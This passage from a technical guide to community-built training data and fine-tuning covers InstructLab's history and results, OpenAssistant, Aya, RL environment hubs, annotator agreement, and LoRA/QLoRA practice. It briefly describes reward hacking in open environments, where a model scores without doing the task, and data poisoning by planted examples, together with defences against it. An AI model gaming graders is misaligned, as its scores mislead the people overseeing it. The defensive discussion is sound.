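| Model | Base | Source of tuning data or feedback | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | Llama 2 13B | Human annotators | 6.65 | 54.58 | 34.80 |
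| Orca-2 | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 | 6.15 | 60.37 | 48.22 |
| WizardLM-13B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 | 7.20 | 54.83 | 43.75 |
| Labradorite-13b | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral-8x7B | 7.23 | 58.89 | 40.11 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral 7B | Public datasets | 6.84 | 60.37 | 41.85 |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | 7.34 | 61.07 | 34.04 |
| Merlinite-7B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral-8x7B | 7.66 | 64.88 | 44.58 |

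Merlinite's results are more convincing than Labradorite's. Merlinite beat both rivals on five of the study's six benchmarks and lost the sixth, a test of common sense, by 0.4 points. Labradorite led on four, but it beat WizardLM in conversation by only 0.03, and both models that learned from GPT-4 were better at mathematics.

The team used MMLU to pick each model's best checkpoint in the knowledge phase and MT-Bench to pick it in the skills phase, so both models' high scores on those two tests partly reflect the selection. Merlinite's lead in mathematics isn't affected by this. The results are good evidence that a cheap, open teacher could produce tuning data about as useful as GPT-4's, but they don't separate the effects of the taxonomy, the filtering and the phased training. IBM trained on all 1.2 million synthetic samples as one planned set, so the results also don't show whether a contribution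 can be added to a finished model, which is what InstructLab needed.

These results are from early 2024, on base models that builders have long since replaced with newer families. Red Hat's current tools also offer other ways to limit forgetting, including orthogonal subspace fine-tuning, which changes the weights only in directions that matter least to what the model already does. Red Hat's *Train the model by using your prepared data* recommends this method for adding new knowledge to an already tuned model.

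### One community build

In May 2024 InstructLab said that it intended to retrain the model at least weekly, and that contributors would see their changes in a model "within days". A weekly schedule would have produced about 70 builds between the launch and the closing of the taxonomy. InstructLab has uploaded seven models to Hugging Face, three of which are GGUF conversions of others. Of the four distinct models, only Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community, last updated on 18 December 2024, has the "community" label. InstructLab's *Model Card for Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community* calls it the first release in a series, but no second one followed.

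Granite-7b-lab, the earlier model that people were improving according to the FAQ, may have included some outside contributions. But it was last updated on 5 June 2024, less than a month after the launch, so it can't have gone through many rounds.

InstructLab's *Community Model Build Process* describes how the team made the December model. The team worked on a single machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips, which it had received by 3 December. It chose pull requests and copied them into the taxonomy on that machine. It then generated the synthetic data, added a shared community dataset, trained in phases and tested the checkpoints. A candidate needed to score about 7.1 on MT-Bench. The instructions also include tests for the skills and facts that contributors had added. Finally, the team chatted with the model to check whether it behaved sensibly, then uploaded it.

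There doesn't seem to be a public total of the contributions accepted into InstructLab's taxonomy. In February 2025 the taxonomy had 1,056 forks, the personal copies from which people propose changes, and 23 pull requests waiting. The forks show interest rather than contributions, because many people who make a fork never submit anything and some wanted the taxonomy for private use. ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / instructlab / instructlab issue stats* counts 1,002 merged pull requests from 150 authors to the code of the InstructLab tool, which is separate from the taxonomy. Some of these were made by bots, and they didn't add knowledge or skills to the model.

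Few people used the community model. One snapshot of the Hugging Face page has it at 20 downloads, against about 9,400 for Granite-7b-lab.

### From a shared model to a toolkit

On 2 September 2025 InstructLab announced that it would split into separate components and become mainly a toolkit for tuning models. On 9 September it archived the taxonomy, which made the taxonomy read-only and ended public contributions to the model. ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the core tool as late as 12 January 2026, but the project has since archived that too.

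Parts of InstructLab's technology are still in use. Red Hat now maintains Training Hub, a library that offers several tuning methods through one interface, and SDG Hub, which generates synthetic data. Training Hub's supervised fine-tuning still runs on InstructLab's training code, according to Red Hat (2025). These tools help organisations tune their own models. They have no public taxonomy or shared model, although a Red Hat page still online in August 2026 says the project intends to retrain its models regularly.

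The announcement attributes the change to "evolving technical needs" and says that separate components would be easier to maintain and use. Red Hat describes a move from an "end-to-end methodology to a more flexible approach". The announcement doesn't mention how many contributions arrived, how good they were or what a build cost.

Commercial demand probably contributed. The customer examples in Dolfi and Chen's slides include a bank's operating procedures, a phone company's call transcripts and IBM's own staff policies. Companies would not put documents like these in a public taxonomy, and a company that tunes a model on them privately needs the tools but not the shared model.

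The pace of model releases was probably another difficulty. IBM moved from Granite 7B to Granite 3.0 and then 3.1 during 2024, so the community was soon contributing to an outdated base. Triagers had to reject skills that the model already had, and newer models could do more to begin with, so five examples of a skill such as rhyming would have added less each year. Neither IBM nor Red Hat has directly confirmed either explanation.

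### Can people maintain a model like software?

InstructLab reproduced some practices of open-source software. Contributors worked on readable text, every example had a named author and a source, and reviewers could discuss changes in public. The production method also avoided conflicts between separately fine-tuned sets of weights, because it trained one model on all the examples together. The team could delete a bad contribution and build again from the base model, much as a programmer removes faulty code and recompiles.

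The comparison is weaker for how contributions affect one another. Git detects when two people edit the same line, but not when two files in different folders teach contradictory things. One question in the project's Oscars example, "Who presented the awards for Best Original Screenplay and Best Adapted Screenplay?", doesn't mention the year. A contributor who covers the next ceremony could submit the same question with a different answer, and it would pass every automatic check. The model would then train on both answers. Less obvious conflicts are also likely. For example, a skill that teaches one-line answers could shorten the model's explanations in unrelated subjects.

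Software projects catch many such problems by testing each change before merging it. An equivalent test for a model is to train it with and without the contribution. Measuring the separate effects of 50 contributions would take 51 full builds, one with everything and 50 that each leave out one contribution. Testing every pair for conflicts would take another 1,225. Even then, two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and the synthetic data generated from five examples might have a smaller effect than that difference. InstructLab tested individual skills only after training on the whole batch, so its tests could show that the model still couldn't rhyme, but not which of the other contributions was responsible.

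Every build also depends on someone with enough hardware. Flinders and Smalley acknowledge in IBM's explainer *What is InstructLab?* that constant retraining needs "GPU-intensive infrastructure". A single build doesn't take an enormous amount of computing, though. Merlinite's training went through about 7.3 million samples, counting repeats. If the average sample had 500 tokens and the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that would take about 340 GPU hours, or a little under two days on a machine like the one InstructLab used. Generating the data would add to this, but weekly builds look possible on the hardware InstructLab had by December 2024. The price of computing alone therefore probably doesn't explain why there was only one community build.

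Control over the builds matters more than their price. IBM describes a cycle in which community members experiment with skills, and IBM merges them and publishes the model. If a software project ignores a programmer's change, the programmer can still compile a private version on a laptop, but an InstructLab contributor could make only a rough version that way and had to wait for IBM to schedule a full build. Anyone can copy the taxonomy under its Apache licence and continue the work, as long as they can supply the hardware and the reviewers.

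Provenance is another problem, one that software projects have had decades to work out. At InstructLab's launch, RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients include IBM and Red Hat, asked whether the industry had the licences and procedures to handle training examples from anyone. The attribution file was a sensible start, but it records only what the contributor declares. The Oscars article came from Wikipedia, whose licence requires adaptations to use the same terms, while InstructLab released its Granite 7B models under Apache 2.0. It is unsettled whether a model trained on questions about an article counts as an adaptation of it, and a triager could not have answered that question by reading the file.

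## Collecting training data from a community

InstructLab asked contributors for a handful of examples and used a larger model to generate the rest. Other projects have people produce the whole dataset and publish it for anyone to train on. Such a dataset doesn't depend on one company's training schedule, and it stays useful after the project has closed. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects and identifies data as one of six areas in which people collaborate on such models.

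### Writing and ranking answers

OpenAssistant was a volunteer attempt to build an open counterpart to ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The website split each conversation into small jobs, so someone who stayed only ten minutes could still contribute something usable. One person wrote an opening question, several others answered it as an assistant would, and others rated the answers, ranked them or wrote a follow-up question.

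Volunteers wrote far more opening questions than the project could use, although many said they enjoyed answering most. Of the 66,497 conversations started, 52,159 had only an opening question and 10,968 were complete. The organisers gave more points for answers and chose at random which questions to continue.

Fine-tuning on this data had mixed results. On a set of standard tests, mostly of common sense and reading, it raised Falcon 40B's score from 72.3 to 74.0 but left Pythia 12B's at 60.3. A tuned LLaMA with 30 billion weights scored 68.0, slightly more than an untuned one with 65 billion. These tests mostly measure what a model learned in pre-training, so they don't measure the main gain from tuning, which is that the models answer questions properly. On a set of tests designed for assistants, the tuned LLaMA scored 0.52 and ChatGPT scored 0.87.

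Training on the rankings improved LLaMA's chat rating but lowered its coding score from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the score fell because the volunteers had ranked answers written by people, whereas preference tuning usually relies on judgements of a model's own answers.

For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick the best of four model-written answers at each turn of a conversation (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. For 44% of the comparisons, the annotators also explained their choice.

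### Correcting translations

Translating an English dataset by machine is the cheapest way to get training data in Yoruba, but the result contains translation errors and questions that few Yoruba speakers would ask. Aya, a year-long project led by the Canadian company Cohere, asked fluent speakers to fix such translations, write their own examples and rate each other's work. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people from 119 countries registered and produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages.

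The organisers loaded about a million machine-translated pairs into the website, but only 7,757 corrected translations reached the final dataset. Volunteers wrote 138,844 pairs from scratch, and most of the rest came from improving each other's work. The machine translations still helped by showing newcomers what a training example looks like.

Volunteers also wrote templates, which turn existing data into prompts. A template such as "Is this review positive or negative?", written in Yoruba, can convert thousands of labelled reviews into training examples. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a model for 101 languages, trained partly on 18.9 million samples made from such templates. That is more than 90 times the size of the hand-written dataset, so the model's overall performance is weak evidence of how much the hand-written pairs helped.

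### Building tasks with automatic graders

Since 2025, much of the open work has moved to environments for reinforcement learning. An environment contains a set of tasks, a way for a model to attempt them, and code that scores each attempt. For example, a bookkeeper could supply 500 sets of accounts with one error in each, a tool for searching them, and a program that checks whether the model found the error. Contributors don't have to write example answers, because reinforcement learning needs only the scores.

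Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, opened a public registry for environments in August 2025. It argued in *Environments Hub* (2025) that open models would fall further behind if start-ups sold the best environments only to large closed labs. Each environment in the registry is a separate package with its own version, so a contributor doesn't need to understand the training code.

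Two months later, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) counted over 400 environments, including over 80 reviewed implementations. The company offered $100 to $500 for simple environments and from $1,000 to over $5,000 for harder ones. People who rebuilt a known benchmark for the larger payments had to reproduce its published scores. This is a good test of a copy, but it doesn't work for new tasks, which have no published scores. The company's undated page *Own Your Intelligence* now advertises more than 2,500 community environments.

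Prime Intellect used environments from the Hub to train INTELLECT-3, starting from a pretrained model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model beat Z.ai's own tuned version by 8% on a coding benchmark. This is encouraging for open environments but weaker evidence for crowdsourcing, because Prime Intellect built most of the training environments itself from other people's open datasets.

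Graders make mistakes too. The INTELLECT-3 team found that its rule for checking mathematical answers rejected some correct ones, so a second model rechecked every answer the rule marked wrong. It didn't recheck the answers marked right, so a wrong answer that the rule accepted still earned a reward. The team also had a small model attempt each problem eight times and used the results to filter out problems that were too easy.

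Other builders have found open environments to be of poor quality. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 147 environments, most of them built by the team itself, and reported problems with "nearly all of the open environments" the team tried. Some had incomplete instructions or no reference solution. Others allowed reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. For instance, if 80% of the payments in a fraud-detection task are legitimate, a model can score 80% by always answering "legitimate". There was no shortage of tasks, since the training run used 30,509 of the 2.2 million available.

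Other groups keep releasing open tasks, and Zarov and colleagues added many of them during training as they came out. Their list includes SWE-rebench V2 for software repair, FineProofs-RL for mathematical proofs and a set from Xiaomi. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* is an effort to agree on a common format. It accepts outside contributions, and a committee with members from Nvidia, Microsoft, Prime Intellect and other companies makes the major technical decisions.

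### How far annotators agree

Anyone collecting preference data needs to check whether the annotators ranking answers agree with each other. Suppose two annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. For each pair of answers, the table shows how many of the three pairs of annotators preferred the same answer.

| Answers compared | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Matching pairs of annotators |
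|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | B | 1 of 3 |
| A and C | A | A | A | 3 of 3 |
| B and C | B | B | B | 3 of 3 |

The annotators agree in 7 of 9 cases, or 78%. But two people who ranked at random would agree half the time, so a fair score subtracts that:

(observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.78 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.56

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

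OpenAssistant merged such rankings with a voting rule called Tideman's method, which accepts the strongest majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Here all three people prefer A and B to C, and two of them prefer A to B, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

Now suppose the three rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The agreement score is −0.33, the lowest that three annotators can get. Tideman's method still returns a ranking, but the winner depends on how it breaks the tie. A training set that holds only the merged ranking doesn't show this disagreement, so publishing the individual rankings as well is better. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

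An agreement score may be low because the instructions were unclear or the annotators careless, in which case the data is poor, or because people want different things. One way to tell is to include some questions where one answer is plainly wrong. If annotators agree on those but disagree elsewhere, the disagreement probably reflects a real difference in values, which would be lost from the data if the disputed prompts were deleted.

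### Review, filters and consent

OpenAssistant automatically removed messages that several users had marked as spam, and moderators checked those flagged for hate speech or personal information. Because users far outnumbered moderators, a page called the Trollboard also ranked users by the complaints against them. An automatic detector rated the deleted messages as more toxic than the ones the project kept. This is some evidence that the moderation worked, but it doesn't show whether reviewers caught factual errors.

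Aya relied on peer review and, halfway through the project, began displaying a quality score based on other volunteers' ratings. The volume of work then rose and answers got longer. Longer answers were partly what the organisers had asked for, and length correlated only weakly with approval (0.27). Early review is more important than a quality score added later, because one person can do a lot of work in the wrong format. At least one Aya contributor submitted 3,684 examples that used passages of text as prompts without asking a question.

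Removing near-duplicates can also discard corrections. To avoid near-identical copies, Aya kept an edited pair only if the edits changed at least five characters, but it kept every pair that volunteers wrote from scratch. If a volunteer wrote that the First World War ended in 1914 and a reviewer changed only the year to 1918, the rule would have dropped the correction and kept the mistake. A better rule is to keep the latest approved version, however small the change.

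Text from chatbots is harder to remove. OpenAssistant banned people for pasting in ChatGPT's answers and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". The search catches only careless copying, and current models rarely use such phrases.

Contributors also need to know what they are agreeing to. OpenAssistant told volunteers that their messages would go into a public dataset. A project can honour a later deletion request in its next release, but it can't recall copies already downloaded or remove the text from models already trained on it. As with model weights, contributors can license only what they own, so a textbook page pasted into an Apache 2.0 dataset such as Aya's still belongs to its publisher.

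### Volunteers compared with a teacher model

Synthetic data is far cheaper than paid annotation. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour. If each comparison took three minutes, the wages came to between about $330,000 and $1.05 million. A teacher model priced at $1 per million tokens could write one 500-token answer per comparison for about $120 in total. Volunteers cost nothing per example, but they need a website, moderators and a reason to return. Aya's contributors were active for five days on average.

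A teacher model can generate any amount of data on any subject it knows well, but the coverage of a community dataset depends on who volunteers. Wolof wasn't among the 101 languages that Aya set out to collect, but its speakers contributed enough for the final dataset to include it. Other languages received few contributions. Aya ended up with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy but only 79 in Kurdish.

People's mistakes are more varied than those of a teacher model, which tends to repeat the same ones. The two main datasets in the first round of INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning came from different organisations, but both contain reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1-0528. Combining them therefore makes the questions more varied but doesn't provide an independent check on the answers.

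The teacher model's licence can also limit how the data is used. Singh and colleagues compared instruction datasets and found that some synthetic ones, including Stanford's Alpaca, didn't allow commercial use. Alpaca's answers came from a closed OpenAI model, so they fell under the kind of restriction IBM avoided by using Mixtral. DeepSeek explicitly allows people to train other models on R1's output, which removes this restriction for datasets like those behind INTELLECT-3. A volunteer who pastes a closed model's answer into an open dataset reintroduces it without anyone noticing.

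For most groups, it makes sense to use a teacher model for subjects where strong models are reliable and a program can check the answers. People's time is better spent on languages the teacher handles badly, facts it never learned and judgements of what they prefer.

### Whose preferences the data hold

A small number of people usually write most of a volunteer dataset. In 12 of the Aya dataset's 65 languages, five or fewer contributors supplied all the examples. Zulu and Sindhi each had only one contributor. A model trained on the Sindhi examples learns that person's dialect, manners and mistakes, and there was no second Sindhi speaker to review the examples.

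A few heavy users also wrote much of OpenAssistant's data. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Only 270 people responded, all recruited through OpenAssistant's chat server, so the figures describe the project's most active members better than all 13,500 contributors. But those members probably contributed the most.

The organisers' preferences also matter, because whoever writes the instructions may influence the model more than any single volunteer. OpenAssistant's guidelines told people who wrote as the assistant to give at least two common viewpoints when asked for an opinion, and Kilcher and colleagues found that the trained models largely followed the guidelines.

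Aya tried to widen participation. The team made the website work on phones, which 46% of users relied on, let people sign in with Google after learning that people in some countries couldn't use Discord, and set up leaderboards for each language. Asia supplied 58.8% of contributions and Africa 27.4%, so the project reached well beyond the usual English-speaking programmers. It was much less successful at spreading the work within each language. The project set no quotas, and outreach didn't find enough people for the smallest groups.

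Community Alignment paid its annotators, so it could choose who took part. For each of its five countries, it includes a subset of annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people across the five subsets. This makes the annotators more representative of those countries, but most of the world is still left out.

A balanced group of annotators doesn't help much if the answers they choose from are all alike. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues found that the English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. For example, someone who has lost a relative and wants religious comfort can't express that preference by choosing among four secular replies.

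The remedy was to instruct one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that emphasised economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned towards a particular set of values using the varied answers beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with only about half the time using ordinary answers.

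In these training experiments, GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. The experiments show that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not that people in Brazil or India prefer a model trained on Community Alignment.

Even with perfectly representative data, a builder must decide whether to train one model for everyone. If 60% of annotators prefer secular comfort and 40% prefer religious comfort, a single model trained on the pooled choices will tend to give everyone secular comfort. Community Alignment records which choices came from the same person, so a builder can instead train separate versions or a model that adapts to each user.

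### Planted examples

A few planted examples can alter a model's behaviour, so reviewers need to check who contributed each example as well as the example itself.

The basic precaution is to record the author, date and source of every example. If an account turns out to be malicious, the project can then remove everything that account submitted, as OpenAssistant's moderators could, and retrain from a clean starting point. Projects can also assign reviewers at random, so that contributors can't approve their friends' work, and limit how much of a dataset any one account can supply. This limit is hard to apply in languages like Sindhi, where it would have removed most of the data. Such a project could pay an outside speaker to check a sample.

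Environments need closer review because they contain code that runs during training. Reviewers should read the grader, run the environment in isolation and check that it rewards honest solutions. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) is a useful example. Each of its three public tasks comes with a description, a change log and two honest solutions. Every fix gets a new version number, and users should repeat their checks before adopting the new version. Each copy of a task also contains a unique string of characters, so anyone can recognise the task in a training set and remove it.

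A training run should name the exact version of each dataset and environment that the reviewers approved. Otherwise a contributor could pass review with a harmless version and change it later.

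## Fine-tuning the weights

Once a dataset is ready, supervised fine-tuning follows nearly the same steps whether it trains all of a model's weights or only an adapter.

### Training on examples

Suppose a housing charity has 5,000 emails from tenants, each with a good reply, and wants a model to draft replies. The training program first puts each pair into the model's chat template, the layout that shows who is speaking. A typical template puts one marker before the email to open the user's turn, another before the reply to open the assistant's turn, and a third after the reply to end that turn.

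The program then measures how badly the model predicts the reply. This measure is the loss, which Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, define in the usual way:

*L*(*θ*) = −∑ₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁; *θ*)

Here *θ* is the weights being trained, *x* is the prompt, and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the example reply. *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply. The sum runs over all the tokens in the reply. If a reply has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. If it assigned every token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, one batch of examples at a time.

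The prompt's tokens don't count towards the loss, because the charity wants a model that writes replies, not tenants' emails. This matters most when prompts are long. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used a customer support dataset in which the average example had 5,513 tokens of input and only 167 of answer.

O'Neill and colleagues at the model-hosting company Baseten planned 1,008 runs on Qwen3 and Llama models to find good settings. The best learning rate was about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, while for adapters it was 0.001 at every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Thirty-eight of the adapter runs at 0.003 failed to improve on the untrained model.

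The charity also needs to hold back perhaps 500 emails that don't duplicate training examples, and measure the loss on them during training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) found that 219 of the 1,964 test examples in a public safety dataset shared a prompt with its training data. O'Neill and colleagues found that a lower held-out loss usually meant better answers when the model, dataset and method stayed the same. Comparing losses across model families was misleading, because Llama models sometimes had a lower loss than Qwen models but wrote worse answers.

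With 5,000 examples, held-out loss was lowest after about two epochs (passes through the data), which is a reasonable starting point for the charity.

### Low-rank adaptation

The common form of adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two much smaller tables to each table of weights *W*. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and named the small tables *B* and *A*. The tuned model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The number of columns in *B* is the rank. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in *W*.

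The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W* and can change every number in it, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. Hu and colleagues proposed that this is enough because adapting a model to a task requires a much simpler change than learning the language did. The program multiplies *BA* by *α*/*r*, where *r* is the rank and *α* is a constant the builder picks. This keeps the best learning rate roughly the same when the rank changes. After training, the builder can permanently add the scaled product to *W*, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

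Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention tables, which combine information from different tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that this works poorly. An adapter with 250 million weights on the attention tables did worse than one with 240 million on the MLP tables, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights. The usual advice now is to adapt all the tables. O'Neill and colleagues found that higher ranks helped up to about 64, and that rank 32 was almost as good with half as many adapter weights.

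An adapter needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but studies differ on how much higher. Thinking Machines Lab found a factor of 10, rising to about 15 in very short runs, while O'Neill and colleagues found a factor of 33. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because O'Neill and colleagues tested rates roughly three times apart, which makes 10 and 33 neighbouring steps in their tests.

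LoRA also takes only about two-thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning, because the program skips most of the gradient computation for *W*. But it saves time less reliably than it saves memory. O'Neill and colleagues measured almost the same time per step for both methods, on a machine that was using only a small part of its computing power.

### QLoRA and memory

QLoRA (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) saves more memory by storing the fixed weights in four bits while keeping the adapter in 16. It divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest value, and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. QLoRA also quantizes each block's scaling factor, which reduces the storage for these factors from 0.5 to about 0.13 bits per weight. It converts each table of weights back to 16 bits when a calculation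 uses it.

The estimates below are for a model with 8 billion weights. Thinking Machines Lab counts about 700 million weights in a rank-256 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million. Each trained weight takes 16 bytes of memory, including its gradient and optimizer data.

| Method | Fixed weights | Trained weights with gradients and optimizer data | Total |
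|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 16.7 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 5.8 GB | 0.7 GB | 6.5 GB |

The 5.8 GB figure is scaled up from the 5 GB that Dettmers and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-weight model. They report that full fine-tuning takes over 780 GB for 65 billion weights. That is 12 bytes per weight, or 96 GB here, so the exact total depends on the precision of the optimizer data. Either way, full fine-tuning needs at least two 80 GB chips, LoRA fits on a 24 GB graphics card, and QLoRA fits on a 12 GB card.

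These totals leave out the intermediate results that the program stores to compute gradients. Those results take up more memory as the text gets longer, so very long documents may still not fit. Most training programs can recompute the results when needed instead of storing them, which is slower but saves a lot of memory.

The rounding seems to do little harm. Dettmers and colleagues matched the results of 16-bit training, and *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) also reports no loss of performance from tuning 4-bit models.

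### How adapters compare with full fine-tuning

Recent comparisons mostly find little or no gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues compared them 72 times, using the same model, dataset and batch size for both methods each time. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower held-out loss every time, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement. When a judge model graded the answers, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better.

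Some reported gaps between full fine-tuning and adapters come from uneven tuning of the learning rate. Alderete and colleagues trained small models, with 400 million weights, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning beat adapters by 2 to 3 points at conventional learning rates, but the lead disappeared on the one design where they searched equally hard for each method's best rate. The content of the examples mattered more. Training the adapter to add a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4 points, while a meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help.

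Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports that a speech recognition model got 25.60% of words wrong after full fine-tuning and 26.28% with LoRA, but the fully tuned model trained on about twice as many hours of audio. In *Donors and Recipients* (2025), the two methods differed by 0.04 points on average but agreed on whether tuning had helped or hurt in only 67% of cases. A builder who tries each method once could easily mistake chance for a real difference.

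LoRA falls behind when the dataset holds more information than the adapter can store. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that networks store about two bits per weight, and estimates that a typical dataset holds about one bit per token. At those rates, the 44 million weights of a rank-16 adapter could store about 88 million tokens of answers. The largest of O'Neill and colleagues' 5,000-example datasets had 15 million, well within this limit, while SEA-LION's 200 billion tokens far exceed it. The calculation is rough, since a model doesn't need to memorise its data to learn from it.

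### Choosing a method

| Situation | First choice |
|---|---|
| The model does the task well when the prompt explains it | A prompt |
| Answers depend on facts that change or need a source | Document retrieval |
| The model needs a consistent style, format or narrow skill | An adapter |
| The dataset is too large for an adapter, and hardware is available | Full fine-tuning |
| The model lacks a language or field, and billions of tokens of text exist | Continued pre-training, then fine-tuning |

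Document retrieval means searching a collection for relevant passages and putting them in the prompt. The charity should use it for tenancy law, because someone can replace an outdated page in a minute, while a model trained on the old rules would need retraining. An adapter could still teach the model the charity's tone.

A large model with a good prompt may also be more reliable than a small tuned one. In Alderete and colleagues' tests, every tuned model beat a prompted 8-billion-weight model on data like the training set. But on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, the tuned models flagged 27% to 66% as unsafe, while the prompted model flagged 2% to 3%. The larger model costs more to run, so whether to use it depends on how varied the real inputs will be.

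*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models learned a specialist field better, and forgot less, when pre-training included a small share of text from that field than when the text appeared only in fine-tuning. Outsiders can rarely repeat the pre-training, but the result favours continued pre-training on a mix of specialist and general text over a long fine-tuning run on specialist text alone.

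### Overfitting and template errors

A model overfits when it learns its training examples too closely. Usually, the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, eight epochs raised the held-out loss on the harder tasks by 40% to 120% above its lowest point. The graded answers didn't get worse, probably because an overfitted model can still write a good reply while giving low probabilities to other good replies. But on IFEval, a test of exact instructions such as word limits, one model's score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The remedy is to stop at about two epochs and collect more examples. Replacing repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

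A wrong chat template can make a well-trained model look broken. The model may print stray markers, write the user's next message or never stop. One common cause is leaving the end-of-reply marker out of the loss, so the model never learns to produce it. Another is using one template in training and a different one when running the model. Builders should use the template that comes with the model, print a few formatted examples before training, and compare them with the text the model receives in use.

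### Lost general ability

A model can score better on the new task while losing other abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), tuning raised a model's maths score from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about format. Multiple-choice tests often miss this damage. Joshi and colleagues found that most losses were in tasks where the model had to write an answer, such as code or maths, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable.

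Fine-tuning with adapters can still weaken a model's general abilities. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters smaller than 0.5% of the model on 1,000 examples per task. General scores fell by 15.4 points on average, and the tuned 14-billion-weight model scored below an untuned one with 1.5 billion. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, removing the adapter restores the original model, but the lost abilities are still missing while the adapter is in use.

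A lower learning rate often helps a model keep its general ability during fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to use software tools. Reducing the learning rate and batch size lowered its score on the new task by 1 point but kept its general ability 9 points higher. They recommend adding the gain on the new task to the change in general ability and choosing the settings with the highest total. Three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices as their full set of nine.

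Lowering the learning rate doesn't always preserve general ability. On bar exam questions, even the best settings for ordinary fine-tuning reduced general ability by 9.9 points. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that the lower of two learning rates did more harm when a pretrained Qwen3 model was trained on reasoning examples. The model's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. A second epoch at the lower rate brought its maths score almost level with the faster run, but IFEval barely recovered. Builders therefore need to measure general ability at each setting.

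Another remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Riemer and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = *L* + *β* × KL(tuned model ‖ original model)

KL measures how far the tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original's, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. With *β* = 0.01, the average loss of general ability shrank from 15.4 points to 1.2, but the gain on the new task also fell, from 2.5 points to 1.8. A weaker penalty (*β* = 0.001), combined with replay of ordinary web text, kept the full gain but lost 2.8 points of general ability on average. With LoRA, the penalty needs little extra memory because switching the adapter off gives the original model's probabilities. Riemer and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so a lower one might have avoided some of the loss without a penalty.

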